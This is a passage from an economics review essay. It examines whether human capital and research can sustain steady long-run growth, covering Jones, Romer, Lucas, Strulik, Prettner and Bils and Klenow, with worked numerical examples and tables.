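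| Percentage points a year | 1950–1993 | 1950–2007 | Since 1950 (2021 survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human capital | 0.63 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Rising research share | 0.97 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Growth of labour force or population | 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Better use of people and machines | – | – | 0.3 |
| More people in work | – | – | 0.2 |
| γ | 0.268 | 0.38 | 0.33 (assumed) |

Human capital contributes between 0.4 and 0.63 points throughout, and population growth never explains more than about a fifth of the total. The research figure is less certain than it looks in the table. In the 2021 version, Jones assumed a value for γ and labour force growth of 1% a year, then calculated how fast the research share must have risen to account for the remaining growth. He got 2% a year, compared with the 3.6% measured for 1950 to 1993. The long-run growth rate of 0.3% in that version follows directly from the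 assumed γ.

Growth need not soon fall to 0.3%, even if the accounting is right about the past. Jones estimates that the world's pool of researchers could grow three- to sevenfold as China, India and other countries develop. With γ at one-third, that would eventually raise incomes by 44 to 91%. If half the gain arrived within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. But growth in the number of researchers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, slowed from 4.1% a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.8% between 2003 and 2018.

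More fundamentally, Fernald and Jones question whether the idea production function will keep its shape. A constant β describes the past fairly well, but ideas could become easier to find after some point, arrive in waves or run out.

Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, restated the position that schooling and research investment contribute to growth only temporarily. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, account for past growth differently, by splitting production into tasks and asking whether people or machines performed them. They find that productivity growth came mainly from better machines. Within tasks, the productivity of capital grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour, so the economy gained by moving work from people to machines. They attribute around half of past growth to automation, according to Markus'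 Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave.

This need not conflict with the earlier accounting, since someone had to design the better machines and the 2002 model attributes discoveries of every kind to research. But it does suggest that rising human skill played a minor part, even within the tasks people were doing.

### Whether the steady total is a coincidence

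Jones argues that several temporary forces could add up to growth of about 2% a year for so long because each contributed steadily. Schooling rose by slightly under a year per decade for most of the century, and the research share grew at a fairly steady percentage rate, at least over the long run. He agrees that it would be an "amazing coincidence" if the forces had followed wildly different paths and happened to cancel out.

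This is convincing for the period after 1950. Jones also did the accounting without assuming constant growth and got similar results. Schooling again contributed 0.63 points, and the sustainable part of growth was between 0.06 and 0.40 points.

The explanation is less convincing for the whole period since 1870. School enrolment began to rise sharply only around 1900, yet incomes were already growing at nearly the modern rate. Jones points to the economic historian Paul David, who found that much of America's nineteenth-century growth came from a rising rate of investment in physical capital. David called this a "grand traverse", a long passage from one growth path to another. When it ended, schooling and research took over, and growth did not fall. Jones's model doesn't explain why they took over at the right time and with about the right strength to keep growth steady, so the explanation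 still relies partly on luck.

The amount of luck required depends on how constant growth was. Fernald and Jones put it at 1.76% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23% from then until 2007, though better measurement explains part of the increase. Within the later period, growth averaged 2.50% from 1950 to 1973 and 1.82% from 1973 to 1995. The rise of about half a percentage point after 1929 is close to schooling's contribution in the accounting, so schooling may have raised growth as well as replacing an older source of it. But the size of the rise depends on the years compared. In his 1995 test, Jones found a rise of only 0.1 percentage points between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987.

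In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find strong evidence that American productivity rises by similar amounts over time, not by similar percentages, and that data from other countries and professional forecasts fit the same pattern. This is the r = 0 case of Ord's equation, in which the percentage growth rate falls as the level rises. If they are right, the steady growth of income per person owes even more to other changes, such as rising schooling and employment, which would have had to offset the slowdown in productivity growth.

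### Rising schooling as the condition for balanced growth

Grossman and colleagues offer a reason why schooling might rise at the rate that keeps growth steady. Their model starts from the falling price of machines, which Jones's accounting leaves out. Between 1947 and 2013, equipment became 3.8% cheaper a year relative to consumer goods, after adjusting for quality. Uzawa's 1961 theorem makes this decline hard to reconcile with balanced growth.

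The difficulty concerns how income divides between workers and the owners of machines. Most estimates suggest that firms cannot easily substitute machines for workers. If so, when effective capital per worker doubles, the earnings of a unit of capital relative to those of a worker fall by more than half, and capital's share of income falls. That share should keep falling as machines get better and cheaper. Output growth is an average of the growth of effective capital and effective labour, weighted by their shares of income, so it should slow towards the growth rate of effective labour. In the United States, however, both the growth rate and capital's share were fairly stable for decades.

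Adding human capital in Lucas's way doesn't help. If one worker with skill 2 is a perfect substitute for two with skill 1, more machines raise the value of skill and of extra workers by the same proportion. In the model of Grossman and colleagues, more machines raise the value of schooling by more than the value of extra workers, so cheaper machines give people a reason to study longer. More educated workers use more machinery, which raises the demand for capital and pushes its share of income back up. With the right production function, the two effects on capital's share cancel out, which Grossman and colleagues call a "dead heat", and growth is constant. Income per person then grows at the rate at which technology improves labour, plus a fixed multiple of the rate at which it improves machines.

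In this account, people get more schooling as machines become cheaper, so it is less of a coincidence that schooling and technology move together. Balanced growth still needs an exact assumption. In a 2015 version of the paper, Grossman and colleagues wrote that it takes "just the right steady gains in education", and they proved that essentially only one family of production functions delivers them. In defense, they note that standard growth models already need equally exact assumptions about people's preferences. They also take the pace of technological progress as given, so the model can explain why growth is steady but not why it is 2%.

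Their path is also balanced only if schooling can rise for ever. In the simplest version, people live for an instant and divide it between school and work. The share of life they spend working shrinks towards zero by a constant percentage each year. *Endogenous Education and Long-Run Factor Shares* (Grossman, Helpman and colleagues, 2021) gives people longer lives, and years of schooling then rise by a constant amount per year, as they did in the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century. But people face the same risk of death at every age, so there is no maximum lifespan. Grossman, Helpman and colleagues accept that a more realistic pattern of ageing would probably threaten balanced growth.

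If schooling reaches a ceiling, growth slows in both models. In Jones's model, growth loses the part that rising schooling contributed. In the model of Grossman and colleagues, better machines would again reduce capital's share of income, and growth would slow towards the rate at which technology improves labour.

Recent American data do not clearly favour either account. Schooling has levelled off, and the loss of that balancing force should have lowered capital's share of income, but the share has risen since about 2000. Grossman and colleagues offer slower productivity growth as a possible explanation. It lowers interest rates by more than it lowers wage growth, which makes staying at school more worthwhile at any given level of technology and raises capital's share. In their calibrations, a slowdown of one percentage point raises that share by several points. How much of the actual rise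 this explains depends on how strongly machines complement schooling, which they describe as the most pressing thing to measure.

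## The view that human capital and research drive growth together

In Jones's model, researchers stop improving once schooling stops rising, and ideas can then keep growing only if the number of researchers does. Lucas's model lets people improve forever but includes no research. From the late 1990s, several economists combined the two in models where researchers keep improving while ideas keep getting harder to find. These models come close to Good's picture of researchers who improve with each generation, but they produce steady growth.

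### Romer's fixed stock of human capital

They built on Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, who treated research as the work of skilled people with free access to every existing idea:

growth rate of A = δ × H_A

H_A is the total human capital of everyone in research, and δ measures how productive research is. This is the idea production function with θ and λ equal to 1 and β equal to 0, so doubling the human capital in research permanently doubles the growth rate. Romer admitted that endless growth in this model is "more like an assumption than a result", and defended the assumption by arguing that recent history gave no evidence that research opportunities were diminishing. Jones and his co-authors later found such evidence in computer chips and crop yields.

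Skilled people in the model can also work in production, and they go wherever the pay is better. The resulting growth rate is:

growth rate = (δ × H − Λ × ρ) / (σ × Λ + 1)

H is the economy's total human capital, ρ the rate at which people discount the future, σ their dislike of uneven consumption, and Λ a number that depends on the technology for making goods. Suppose Λ and σ are 1, ρ is 2%, and ideas would grow by 6% a year if all human capital went into research. Then a third of it does, and growth is 2%. An economy with twice the human capital grows by 5%, because it also puts a larger share into research. With a third as much human capital, growth is zero, since the rewards of research are too small and too distant for anyone to give up wages in production. The number of unskilled workers doesn't affect growth, which is why Romer thought a large home population in China or India could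 not substitute for trade with the rest of the world.

Romer held the stock of human capital, H, fixed, partly to keep the mathematics simple and partly because people have limited years to learn and their skills, unlike their designs, are lost when they die. Romer also measured human capital by the years a person spends out of the labour market to acquire it, so a college-educated engineer today has the same human capital as one a century ago. Today's engineer gets more done because they can draw on a century of solved design problems. By this measure, much of the apparent improvement in researchers comes from a larger stock of ideas.

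If human capital did grow, Romer's equation would make growth explosive. With H_A rising by 0.9% a year, the growth rate of ideas would also rise by 0.9% a year, doubling about every 77 years. Prettner rules out combining growing human capital with Romer's equation in *Public education, technological change and economic prosperity* because long-run growth has shown no such acceleration. A model with this kind of research equation needs β above zero for researchers to improve steadily while the economy grows at a steady rate.

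### Models in which researchers improve

Arnold (1998), in *Growth, Welfare, and Trade in an Integrated Model of Human-Capital Accumulation*, combined Lucas's equation for learning with research that gets harder, and kept the population constant. Arnold's later restatement, *A Generalized Multi-Country Endogenous Growth Model*, gives the formula for growth. In the simplest case, where σ = 1, skill grows at the rate B − ρ, where B is the effectiveness of study and ρ is the discount rate, and income grows 1+γ times as fast. If B is 5%, ρ is 4% and γ is 0.3, skill grows by 1% a year and income by 1.3%. Research productivity does not appear in the formula because, as in Jones's model, it affects only the level of the stock of ideas in the long run.

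Arnold's model has no physical capital, but Funke and Strulik (2000) included it in *On endogenous growth with physical capital, human capital and product variety*. Like Arnold, they assumed a constant population, so, as Prettner points out, rising skill has the role that population growth has in Jones's model.

In Jones's model, falling birth rates eventually slow progress. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2001) addressed this concern in *Is Declining Productivity Inevitable?* and concluded that population growth is neither necessary for economic growth nor conducive to it. Renström and Spataro, in *Population Growth and human capital*, trace this result to how people acquire skill in Dalgaard and Kreiner's model. Learning uses up goods instead of time, and a larger population has to spread those goods over more learners.

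Strulik (2005), in *The Role of Human Capital and Population Growth in R&D-based Models*, distinguished research that creates new products from research that improves existing ones. C.-W. Li had shown in 2000 that earlier models with both kinds of research produced lasting growth without population growth only under two exact assumptions about how much knowledge passes within and between the two kinds. Strulik dropped those assumptions and relied on rising skill to keep ideas growing in a stable population.

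In the other models, people mostly learn by giving up their own time, but in Prettner's model the government taxes wages to hire teachers who could otherwise have done research or made goods. In a simulation based on the euro area from 1960 to 2010, spending an extra 1% of GDP on education eventually raises growth per person from 2.45% to 2.73% a year. Growth falls at first, because some researchers have become teachers and the children they teach have not yet started work, and it takes about three generations to reach the new rate.

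### Steady improvement and steady growth

Arnold's, Strulik's and Prettner's models share one result. If skill grows at a rate g_h and the number of researchers at a rate n, research input, h^θ × L_A, grows at θ × g_h + n. As in Jones's model, ideas in the long run grow γ times as fast as research input:

long-run growth rate of A = γ × (θ × g_h + n)

Jones's γ × n is the case where g_h is zero. When skill keeps growing, ideas keep growing even if the number of researchers is constant. Income per person grows at g_h plus the growth rate of ideas, because production workers are also becoming more skilled.

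Lucas used Denison's estimate that American skill grew by 0.9% a year. If skill grows at that rate, γ is 0.3 (within the range of Jones's estimates), θ is 1 and the population is constant, then ideas grow by 0.3 × 0.9%, or 0.27% a year, and income per person grows by about 1.2% a year. After 77 years, each researcher does the work of two researchers at the start, and the stock of ideas is 23% larger. The table shows variations on this example, all with γ at 0.3.

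| Growth of skill | θ | Population growth | Growth of ideas | Growth of income per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 1 | 0 | 0.27% | 1.17% |
| 0.9% | 2 | 0 | 0.54% | 1.44% |
| 0.9% | 1 | 1% | 0.57% | 1.47% |
| 1.8% | 1 | 0 | 0.54% | 2.34% |
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 0.30% | 0.30% |

If researchers improve twice as fast, ideas grow twice as fast, but growth does not keep accelerating, because new ideas in these models make people richer without making them better at learning. Models in which new ideas also improve learning behave differently. The table also shows that little of the benefit of skill comes through research. In the first row, better workers in production account for more than three-quarters of growth.

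The 0.9% is a generous input. Denison's figure comes from decades when schooling was rising, and the formula needs a rate that can last.

Strulik fitted a model of this kind to the United States in a companion paper, *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2005). He attributes 1.25 points of the 1.75% annual growth per person to ideas and 0.5 to skill. Research input grows by about 1.9% a year, of which 1.44 points come from the labour force, so γ has to be roughly 0.65, about twice Jones's figure. The estimates differ because Strulik assumes a balanced growth path, where the share of people in research is constant, while Jones counted researchers and found their number growing by 4.8% a year. If that count is even roughly right, Strulik's model counts some growth as permanent that came from a rising research share. With γ at 0.3 and Strulik's other figures, lasting growth would be nearer 1.1% a year.

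### Population growth as a drag

According to the formula, faster population growth should speed up the creation of ideas. But it can also slow the growth of skill, which can lower growth per person.

In Strulik's model, newborns arrive with no skill and bring down the average, so population growth reduces the growth of skill per person one for one. If people study enough to raise total skill by 1.4% a year, skill per person also grows by 1.4% when the population is constant, but by only 0.4% when the population grows by 1%. Total research input grows at the same rate in both cases (with θ at 1), so ideas do too, but income per person grows one percentage point more slowly when the population is growing.

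That calculation holds study time fixed. In the full model, people who care about their descendants save and study more when the family is growing, which has the opposite effect on growth. An extra percentage point of population growth lowers growth per person by 0.37 points if people give no weight to the number of their descendants, but raises it by 0.16 points if they weigh every descendant's consumption equally. Strulik's central case sets the weight halfway between these, and growth per person then falls by only 0.05 points.

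In Prettner's version, more children per adult means fewer teachers per child. Prettner and Werner (2014), in *Human capital, basic research, and applied research*, let parents choose how many children to have and how much time to spend teaching each, and parents who want more children teach each one less. This is a better explanation than dilution by newborns because it rests on a choice families make. Renström and Spataro point out that models combining research and human capital mostly get a negative effect by writing one into the equation for skill. Lucas's original equation has no such term and, as Arnold notes, implies that newborns inherit their parents' current skill.

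Prettner cites five studies that find a negative association between population growth and economic growth in the twentieth century, and one by Michael Kremer that finds a positive association in earlier times. Strulik cites one of those five, by Brander and Dowrick, to support the claim that the correlation is close to zero. Renström and Spataro report little or no evidence from the past 200 years that faster population growth raises economic growth once education, institutions, country size and trade are taken into account.

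This evidence supports the models less than it seems to. Most of it compares countries, and a negative correlation across countries fits Jones's model too. Strulik's and Prettner's models also allow either sign, as does the later model in *Endogenous education and the reversal in the relationship between fertility and economic growth* (Bucci and Prettner, 2020), so finding either sign hardly tests them. Huang argues in *The Role of Population and Human Capital in Determining the Economic Growth Rate* that population growth does raise income growth, but that the effect is hard to see because skill grew faster as population growth slowed.

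Prettner's euro-area simulation also counts against the paper's prediction that population growth lowers growth per person in rich countries with good schools. Under the simulation's parameter values, population growth has this effect only if skill nearly doubles in each 25-year generation, but skill rises by about 13%. Doubling population growth from 0.5% to 1% a year would therefore raise growth per person from 2.45% to about 3.3%, the opposite of what the cited studies find.

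The models are more useful for thinking about a shrinking population. In the earlier example, where the number of researchers falls by 1% a year and skill is constant, the stock of ideas levels off at 1.59 times its starting level. If skill grows by 0.9% a year, research input falls by only 0.1% a year, and the stock of ideas levels off at about 3.1 times its starting level. If skill grows by more than 1% a year, the stock of ideas grows without limit.

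Boikos, Bucci and Sequeira (2022), in *May Human Capital Rescue the Empty Planet?*, work through this case. In their first version, a falling population raises skill per person by exactly as much as it reduces numbers, which is hard to believe. Their second version assumes a smaller benefit from smaller classes, since studies find that cutting a class from 25 pupils to 15 improves results only slightly. In that version, ideas stop growing if the population shrinks fast enough. When they fit it to data, ideas do eventually stop growing, but income per person keeps rising because skill per person keeps rising.

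### The equation for skill that the models take from Lucas

That last result, like the others, depends on skill growing without limit. Arnold, Strulik and Prettner all make the gain in skill proportional to the skill people already have, which is Lucas's assumption that ζ equals 1. Ribeiro (2000), in *A Nonscale Growth Model with R&D and Human Capital Accumulation*, is unusually explicit about this assumption. Skill grows by the same proportion in every period "up to infinity", on the grounds that "there is always something new to learn". Since people die, Ribeiro also has to assume that parents pass all their knowledge on to their children.

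Prettner derives the same law from evidence that others use against it. Jones uses the wage-based estimate of 7% per year of schooling and assumes that everyone starts from the same baseline, whatever their parents knew. Prettner uses a similar estimate, 9.1%, but assumes that children start from their parents' level. If schooling stays the same for four generations, skill does not change in Jones's equation but rises by 61% in Prettner's simulation. Groth (2015), in *Lecture notes in Economic Growth*, agrees with Jones on this point. The wage data cannot settle this disagreement, because they compare people with more and less schooling and do not show where each generation starts.

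Prettner justifies the assumption on the grounds that people learn from their parents and peers even without formal teaching. Prettner adds that a model without such learning would produce no lasting growth, contrary to the record of modern economies, but this makes the assumption desirable without providing evidence for it. The assumption is also open to the objection that Jones raised against Lucas. In Prettner's model, the growth rate of skill is proportional to the number of teachers per child. According to Prettner's figures, Japanese primary schools had 46% more teachers per pupil in 2009 than in 1971, so skill should have grown 46% faster.

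Romer recognized the difficulty in 1990. Models in which human capital grows without limit, including Lucas's, count "a notion of knowledge that can outlive any individual" as part of a person's skill, which is lost when the person dies. Romer treated knowledge and skill separately, and so had to hold skill fixed.

If ζ is below 1, skill growth fades and the formula reduces to Jones's γ × n, though the decline can be slow. For example, if ζ is 0.5 and study time is constant, skill growth that starts at 0.9% a year takes about 220 years to halve.

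## Whether skill can keep compounding across generations

Lucas's model and the models that add research to it share one equation for skill:

change in h = constant × h^ζ

The constant depends on how much and how effectively people study. This is Ord's equation, with skill as the growing quantity and ζ as the exponent, so growth is steady only if ζ is exactly 1.

### The exponent below, at and above 1

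Lucas showed that if ζ, the exponent on existing skill, is below 1, the growth rate of skill falls toward zero however much people study. Skill still never stops rising. Groth solves an equation of the same form for ideas produced by a fixed number of researchers, and finds that the level of ideas eventually passes any limit while its growth rate approaches zero. At ζ = 0.5, skill eventually grows roughly with the square of time.

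Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, used physical capital to work through a case Lucas did not discuss, an exponent just above 1. In his example, output equals capital to the power 1.05, so 20% more capital yields a little over 21% more output. Solow thought increasing returns this weak might be impossible to detect in data. Yet if people invest 10% of output and the capital stock starts at one year's output, output becomes infinite in about 200 years.

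The date is so early partly because capital in the example initially grows by 10% a year. At the 2.4% a year that Denison measured for American capital, the explosion would be about 830 years away by the same formula. Solow did not mean such dates literally, and the slower start doesn't affect the main argument. Permanent steady growth needs an exponent of exactly 1, and Solow compared counting on that to believing in the tooth fairy. Nobody can defend the model by supposing that the explosion is a million years away, because the exponent would then have to be so close to 1 that no one could tell the difference.

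In the model, skill becomes infinite after 1/((ζ−1) × starting growth rate) years. The table illustrates this using Denison's estimate that American skill grew by 0.9% a year. Neither Lucas nor Solow made this calculation.

| ζ | Growth rate after 100 years | Skill after 100 years (starting at 1) | Skill becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62% | 2.10 | never |
| 0.95 | 0.86% | 2.41 | never |
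| 1 | 0.90% | 2.46 | never |
| 1.05 | 0.94% | 2.51 | about 2,200 years |
| 1.5 | 1.64% | 3.31 | about 220 years |

A century of good data might reveal an exponent ζ of 1.5, but it could not distinguish 0.95 from 1.05, even though growth dies out at 0.95 and explodes at 1.05. When ζ is near 1, the growth rate depends only weakly on the level of skill, and skill rises only about 2.5-fold in a century. At ζ = 1.05, skill must rise about a millionfold for the growth rate to double.

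This partly weakens Solow's objection. Growth that stays constant forever requires an exponent of exactly 1, but the historical record covers only a century or two. At 0.95 or 1.05, growth would still be 0.83% or 0.99% after 200 years, so an economy could grow almost steadily for that long with an exponent that is only close to 1.

It also means that a century of steady improvement is no evidence against mildly increasing returns. Such returns make little difference at human speed because the starting rate is so low. With the same ζ of 1.05, something that started out improving by 100% a year would become infinite after 20 years.

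### What earnings show about one person's learning

Earnings over a person's lifetime are another kind of evidence, since they rise quickly at first and then level off. If economists could tell how much of the levelling off happens because learning gets harder, they could estimate ζ for individuals.

Lucas relied on Rosen's *A Theory of Life Earnings* (1976) for the claim that earnings are consistent with ζ = 1. Weiss's *A Multiplicative Model of Investment in Human Capital* (1976) explains the proportional form that Rosen used. Jobs that teach more pay less at first. In the proportional form, a job that raises a person's earning capacity by 3% a year costs a novice and an expert the same share of current earnings. In the main alternative, from Yoram Ben-Porath, a given dollar gain costs everyone the same number of dollars. An expert who gives up a quarter of their earnings then invests more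 dollars than a novice who does the same. But extra dollars bring diminishing gains, so the expert's skill grows by a smaller percentage, which is a version of ζ below 1.

Weiss points out that nobody can observe the production of skill directly. Economists can only compare the two forms by the earnings they imply. In Weiss's simplest version of the proportional form, earnings grow at a constant percentage rate while people are training on the job and then decline, whereas actual earnings flatten out gradually. To improve the fit, Weiss suggests adding an effect of age or changing the terms on which people trade present earnings for future ones. Because the model can be adjusted in these ways, a good fit is weak evidence for ζ = 1.

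By contrast, Heckman (1976), in *Estimates of a Human Capital Production Function Embedded in a Life-Cycle Model*, found that people with more skill appeared to learn less from an hour of training. He noted that economists had assumed the opposite without much justification. The effect is hard to estimate because hours at work include an unknown amount of training. Dividing earnings by hours therefore understates what a person could earn by only producing, especially at the ages when people train most. Heckman addressed this by estimating training time together with the rest of the model. Taken at face value, his result puts ζ for individuals below zero.

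Heckman's estimate, like Rosen's, relies on modeling hours that nobody observed, so treating it as a measurement would be rash. But the evidence on individuals is at best consistent with an exponent of 1, and some of it suggests an exponent well below 1.

### Passing skill to the next generation

Even if Rosen was right about individuals, skill would stop compounding when people died unless the next generation inherited some of it. Lucas's model therefore requires each generation to start at a skill level proportional to the one its elders reached.

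Skill can keep compounding even if children start with only a fixed fraction of their elders' final skill. Suppose people multiply their starting skill by 5 over a lifetime of learning. If children start with a quarter of their elders' final skill, each generation ends up 25% more skilled than the last. If children always start from 1, every generation ends up at 5. Lucas took the link between children's starting skill and their elders' final skill as an instance of a general fact, that "human capital accumulation is a social activity".

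Bils and Klenow (2000), in *Does Schooling Cause Growth?*, turned the inheritance assumption into a parameter, τ:

skill of a worker = (skill of the older generation)^τ × e^(effect of schooling + effect of experience)

The older generation is 25 years older and includes anyone the worker learns from, whether at school or on the job. At τ = 0, people learn the same amount from a year of schooling whoever teaches them. This case gives the standard equation that labour economists fit to wages, and Jones uses a version of it. At τ = 1, doubling the older generation's skill doubles the next generation's, and skill grows from one generation to the next even if schooling never changes. Prettner's model is of this kind. When τ is between 0 and 1, growth in skill requires ever more schooling or longer working lives.

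If a country permanently adds enough schooling to make the first generation 10% more skilled than it would otherwise be, the gain stays at 10% in later generations when τ = 0. When τ is above 0, the gain grows because better-taught people also make better teachers. At τ = 0.5, it is 10%, 15% and 18% in the first three generations and eventually levels off at 21%. At τ = 1, it compounds without limit, rising from 10% in the first generation to 21%, 33% and 46% in the next three.

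A shortfall in τ slows the growth of skill more than the same shortfall in ζ. When ζ is below 1, people still keep everything their elders knew and add to it, though by a shrinking percentage. When τ is below 1, part of any gain is lost each time skill passes to the next generation, so skill approaches a ceiling. If schooling and experience are constant, the growth rate is multiplied by τ every generation. A rate of 0.9% a year falls to 0.73% after a century if τ is 0.95, and to 0.18% if τ is 0.67. If τ is a third, the rate falls to 0.1% after 50 years.

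Above 1, the growth rate rises every generation, so growth is explosive. Skill still stays finite at every date because each generation takes 25 years. Ord describes this effect of generation time.

American history gives a fairly strong reason to doubt that τ equals 1. By Jones's figures, each year of schooling adds about 7% to skill, and average schooling rose from 4 years to 13 over the twentieth century. If τ were 1, each of those nine extra years would have raised a generation's skill relative to the previous generation's by another 7%. With 25 years between generations, skill would have been growing about 2.5 percentage points a year faster by the end of the century. (This is a rough calculation from these figures, not a published estimate.) Yet growth in income per person stayed near 2% a year throughout. Lucas's word "proportional" allows for some skill to be lost between generations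 even if τ is 1, but such a loss would lower growth at both ends of the century without removing the increase between them.

Longer lives are the other possible source of growth when τ is below 1, because people who expect to live longer have more reason to study. Groth reports that women's life expectancy in whichever country had the highest has risen by almost a quarter of a year per year since 1840. Suppose life expectancy keeps rising by 0.2 years a year, people spend a fifth of their lives at school, and each year at school raises skill by 10%. Skill then grows by 0.4% a year, even with no inheritance. Reaching Denison's 0.9% this way would require life expectancy to rise by 45 years a century.

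Groth calls the calculation a thought experiment because there is little or no evidence that each extra year of schooling raises skill by the same percentage, however long people have already studied. Groth thinks there is some support for a different assumption, that skill rises with some power of the years spent at school. Under that assumption, the growth rate of skill falls towards zero even if people keep living longer indefinitely.

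### Bils and Klenow's estimates across countries

Bils and Klenow wanted to explain the well-known finding that countries with higher school enrolment in 1960 grew faster over the next 30 years. Each extra year of schooling implied by enrolment rates went with 0.30 percentage points more annual growth in income per person. Part of this came from a growing share of people in those countries having jobs, and part from changes in machines per worker. Removing both left 0.23 points of extra annual growth in skill and technology combined, and Bils and Klenow asked how much of it could be growth in skill.

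They estimated the skill of every age group from 20 to 59 in 85 countries, in 1960 and in 1990. They took each group's schooling from census figures collected by UNESCO, and extended the series backwards to estimate the skill of each group's teachers too. They based the effect of experience on wage studies from 52 countries and the effect of schooling on studies from 56, in which a year of school raised wages by 9.9% on average. Returns were lower in better-educated countries. According to their fitted curve, an extra year raises wages by 21.6% where people have 2 years of schooling, 11.4% where they have 6, and 8.5% where they have 10.

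They had no direct measurement of τ, so they looked for the highest plausible value. A higher τ makes skill grow faster. Above a certain value, skill alone would have grown faster than skill and technology together, which rose by 1.6% a year on average. Technology would then have declined over 30 years, which they considered implausible. This upper limit on τ depends on how quickly the returns to schooling diminish.

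| Returns to further schooling | τ | Extra annual skill growth per extra year of 1960 schooling (percentage points) | Share of the link with growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall steeply (best estimate) | 0 | −0.10 | none |
| Fall steeply | 0.19 (limit) | −0.09 | none |
| Fall moderately | 0.33 | 0.03 | about an eighth |
| Fall moderately | 0.46 (limit) | 0.05 | under a quarter |
| Constant | 0 | 0.05 | about a fifth |
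| Constant | 0.33 | 0.09 | over a third |
| Constant | 0.67 (limit) | 0.17 | over two-thirds |

Schooling is the main explanation only in the last case, which requires two unlikely assumptions. The first is that returns to schooling are constant, which is almost four standard errors from the best estimate. The second is that technology contributed nothing to average growth. When Bils and Klenow attributed just a tenth of growth to technology and kept the returns within three standard errors of their estimate, τ could be no higher than 0.34, and schooling explained about 30% of the link. They concluded that the true share is probably less than a third, and likely much less.

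Differences in how much schooling workers already had can explain the negative numbers in the table. Countries with high enrolment in 1960 mostly had high enrolment before then too, so their workers' schooling was already high and did not rise much faster than elsewhere. An extra year of enrolment went with a rise in workers' schooling by 1990 that was only 0.04 years larger. If the first years of schooling are also worth the most, countries that started with very little schooling gained more skill than those that started with a lot.

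This finding concerns differences between countries and does not mean that rising skill was unimportant. Skill accounts for most of the average growth in skill and technology combined in every version, including 1.39 of the 1.60 points in the version with steeply falling returns and no inheritance.

The limits on τ are also less certain than they look. Bils and Klenow acknowledge that wage studies may overstate the effect of schooling, because able people tend to stay at school longer and would have earned more anyway. If so, skill grew more slowly than the calculation assumes, which would allow a higher τ. But the limits may be too high if skill also helps a country use better technology. When Bils and Klenow supposed that 1% more skill raises technology by a third of a percent, the limit on τ in the most favourable case fell from 0.67 to 0.35. Schooling then explained less of the correlation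 than before, because the weaker inheritance outweighed the gain in technology.

Earnings provide more direct evidence on whether skill passes from one generation to the next. If each generation of pupils has much better teachers than the last, young workers should earn unusually well compared with older ones, especially in fast-growing countries. Bils and Klenow looked for this pattern in 52 countries and did not find it. They put the result less strongly in an earlier version, *Does Schooling Cause Growth or the Other Way Around?* (1998), which reported that earnings rose with experience only modestly less, if at all, in faster-growing countries.

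They also compared countries with the same enrolment in 1960 but different amounts of past schooling. If a high level of schooling kept growth high permanently, as it would at τ = 1, the countries with better-educated adults should have grown faster. Those countries tended to grow more slowly, though the difference was only marginally significant.

Researchers have struggled to find any effect of teachers' measured qualifications on pupils' results, which would suggest a low τ. Bils and Klenow mention this evidence but rightly don't rely on it, because people also learn from parents and colleagues.

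Bils and Klenow think the rest of the correlation may arise because growth causes schooling. People who expect wages to rise have more reason to study, since they give up earnings at today's low wage and use their skills when wages are higher. In Bils and Klenow's model, an extra percentage point of expected growth leads people to stay at school for 1.4 to 2.5 more years, enough to account for over a third of the correlation and perhaps all of it. This part of the argument is less secure than the negative part, since studies of individuals find that people respond less strongly to the rewards of schooling than the model assumes. Good government could also raise both schooling and growth, and neither explanation requires skill to compound.

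### Why steady growth needs a proportional law somewhere

Other theories of growth also rely on exact assumptions, so switching to one of them would not avoid the kind of doubt raised about ζ and τ. If income grows by the same percentage forever, its yearly increase is by definition proportional to its level, so a model of such growth must contain an exactly proportional law somewhere. *Population and Ideas* (Jones 1998) treats the whole literature on the sources of growth as a search for the right place to put that law. The law applies to skill in Lucas's model, ideas in Romer's, capital in AK models, and population in Jones's.

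Several economists later generalized this point. Growiec (2010) argues that any model capable of exponential growth depends on some exact condition, because the assumption of exponential growth creates that requirement. Solow's complaint about luck therefore applies to all such models. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) defend innovation-based theories as more general than they appear, but an economist who wants exponential growth to continue forever still has to choose where in the model to assume proportional growth.

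Jones asks for an intuitive and compelling reason to assume that a quantity grows in proportion to its size. The case is stronger for population than for skill, since reproduction is naturally proportional to the number of people. It is much less obvious why someone with twice the skill should gain twice as much from the same hour of study. Children also grow up able to have children of their own, but someone has to spend time teaching them what their parents learned.

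A more radical reply is that nothing has to grow exponentially. Horii (2023), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, starts from how statisticians measure growth. They compare the quantities of many kinds of product in neighbouring years, using the same prices for both, and then link the yearly rates into a series. Suppose firms introduce a fixed number of new products each year, and every product follows the same life cycle: it gets cheaper or better compared with newer ones, people buy more of it, and eventually its share of their spending shrinks. The mix of young and old products is then the same every year, and so is the average growth in quantities. Measured growth therefore stays constant and positive, even though the number of products rises only linearly and no product's quantity or quality grows exponentially.

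Horii adds that such growth may not represent a matching rise in welfare over the long run. The argument also applies only to measured income, so it doesn't show that skill can compound. But if Horii is right, income could have grown steadily for 150 years with ζ and τ both well below 1, which removes one of the main reasons for believing that skill does compound. Horii cites Lucas's exponent as a clear example of an economist justifying an exact assumption by its result. This is a little unfair, since Lucas did cite Rosen's evidence, but Lucas also wrote that sustained growth was what recommended the assumption.

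## What the data show about schooling and the quality of researchers

Skill certainly rose during the twentieth century, whatever the values of ζ and τ. Denison's estimate of 0.9% a year covers only 1909 to 1957. Economists have since measured workforce skill in more detail and mostly found that it grew more slowly. They have no comparable series for researchers, so any estimate of how much researchers have improved has to start from the workforce data and depends on how closely scientists resemble the workforce.

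### How wages turn schooling into skill

Nobody can observe skill directly, so growth accountants infer it from relative wages. A profit-maximising firm keeps hiring each type of worker until one more hour of work adds no more to revenue than it costs. If university graduates earn twice as much per hour as people who left after high school, an hour of a graduate's work should add about twice as much to output.

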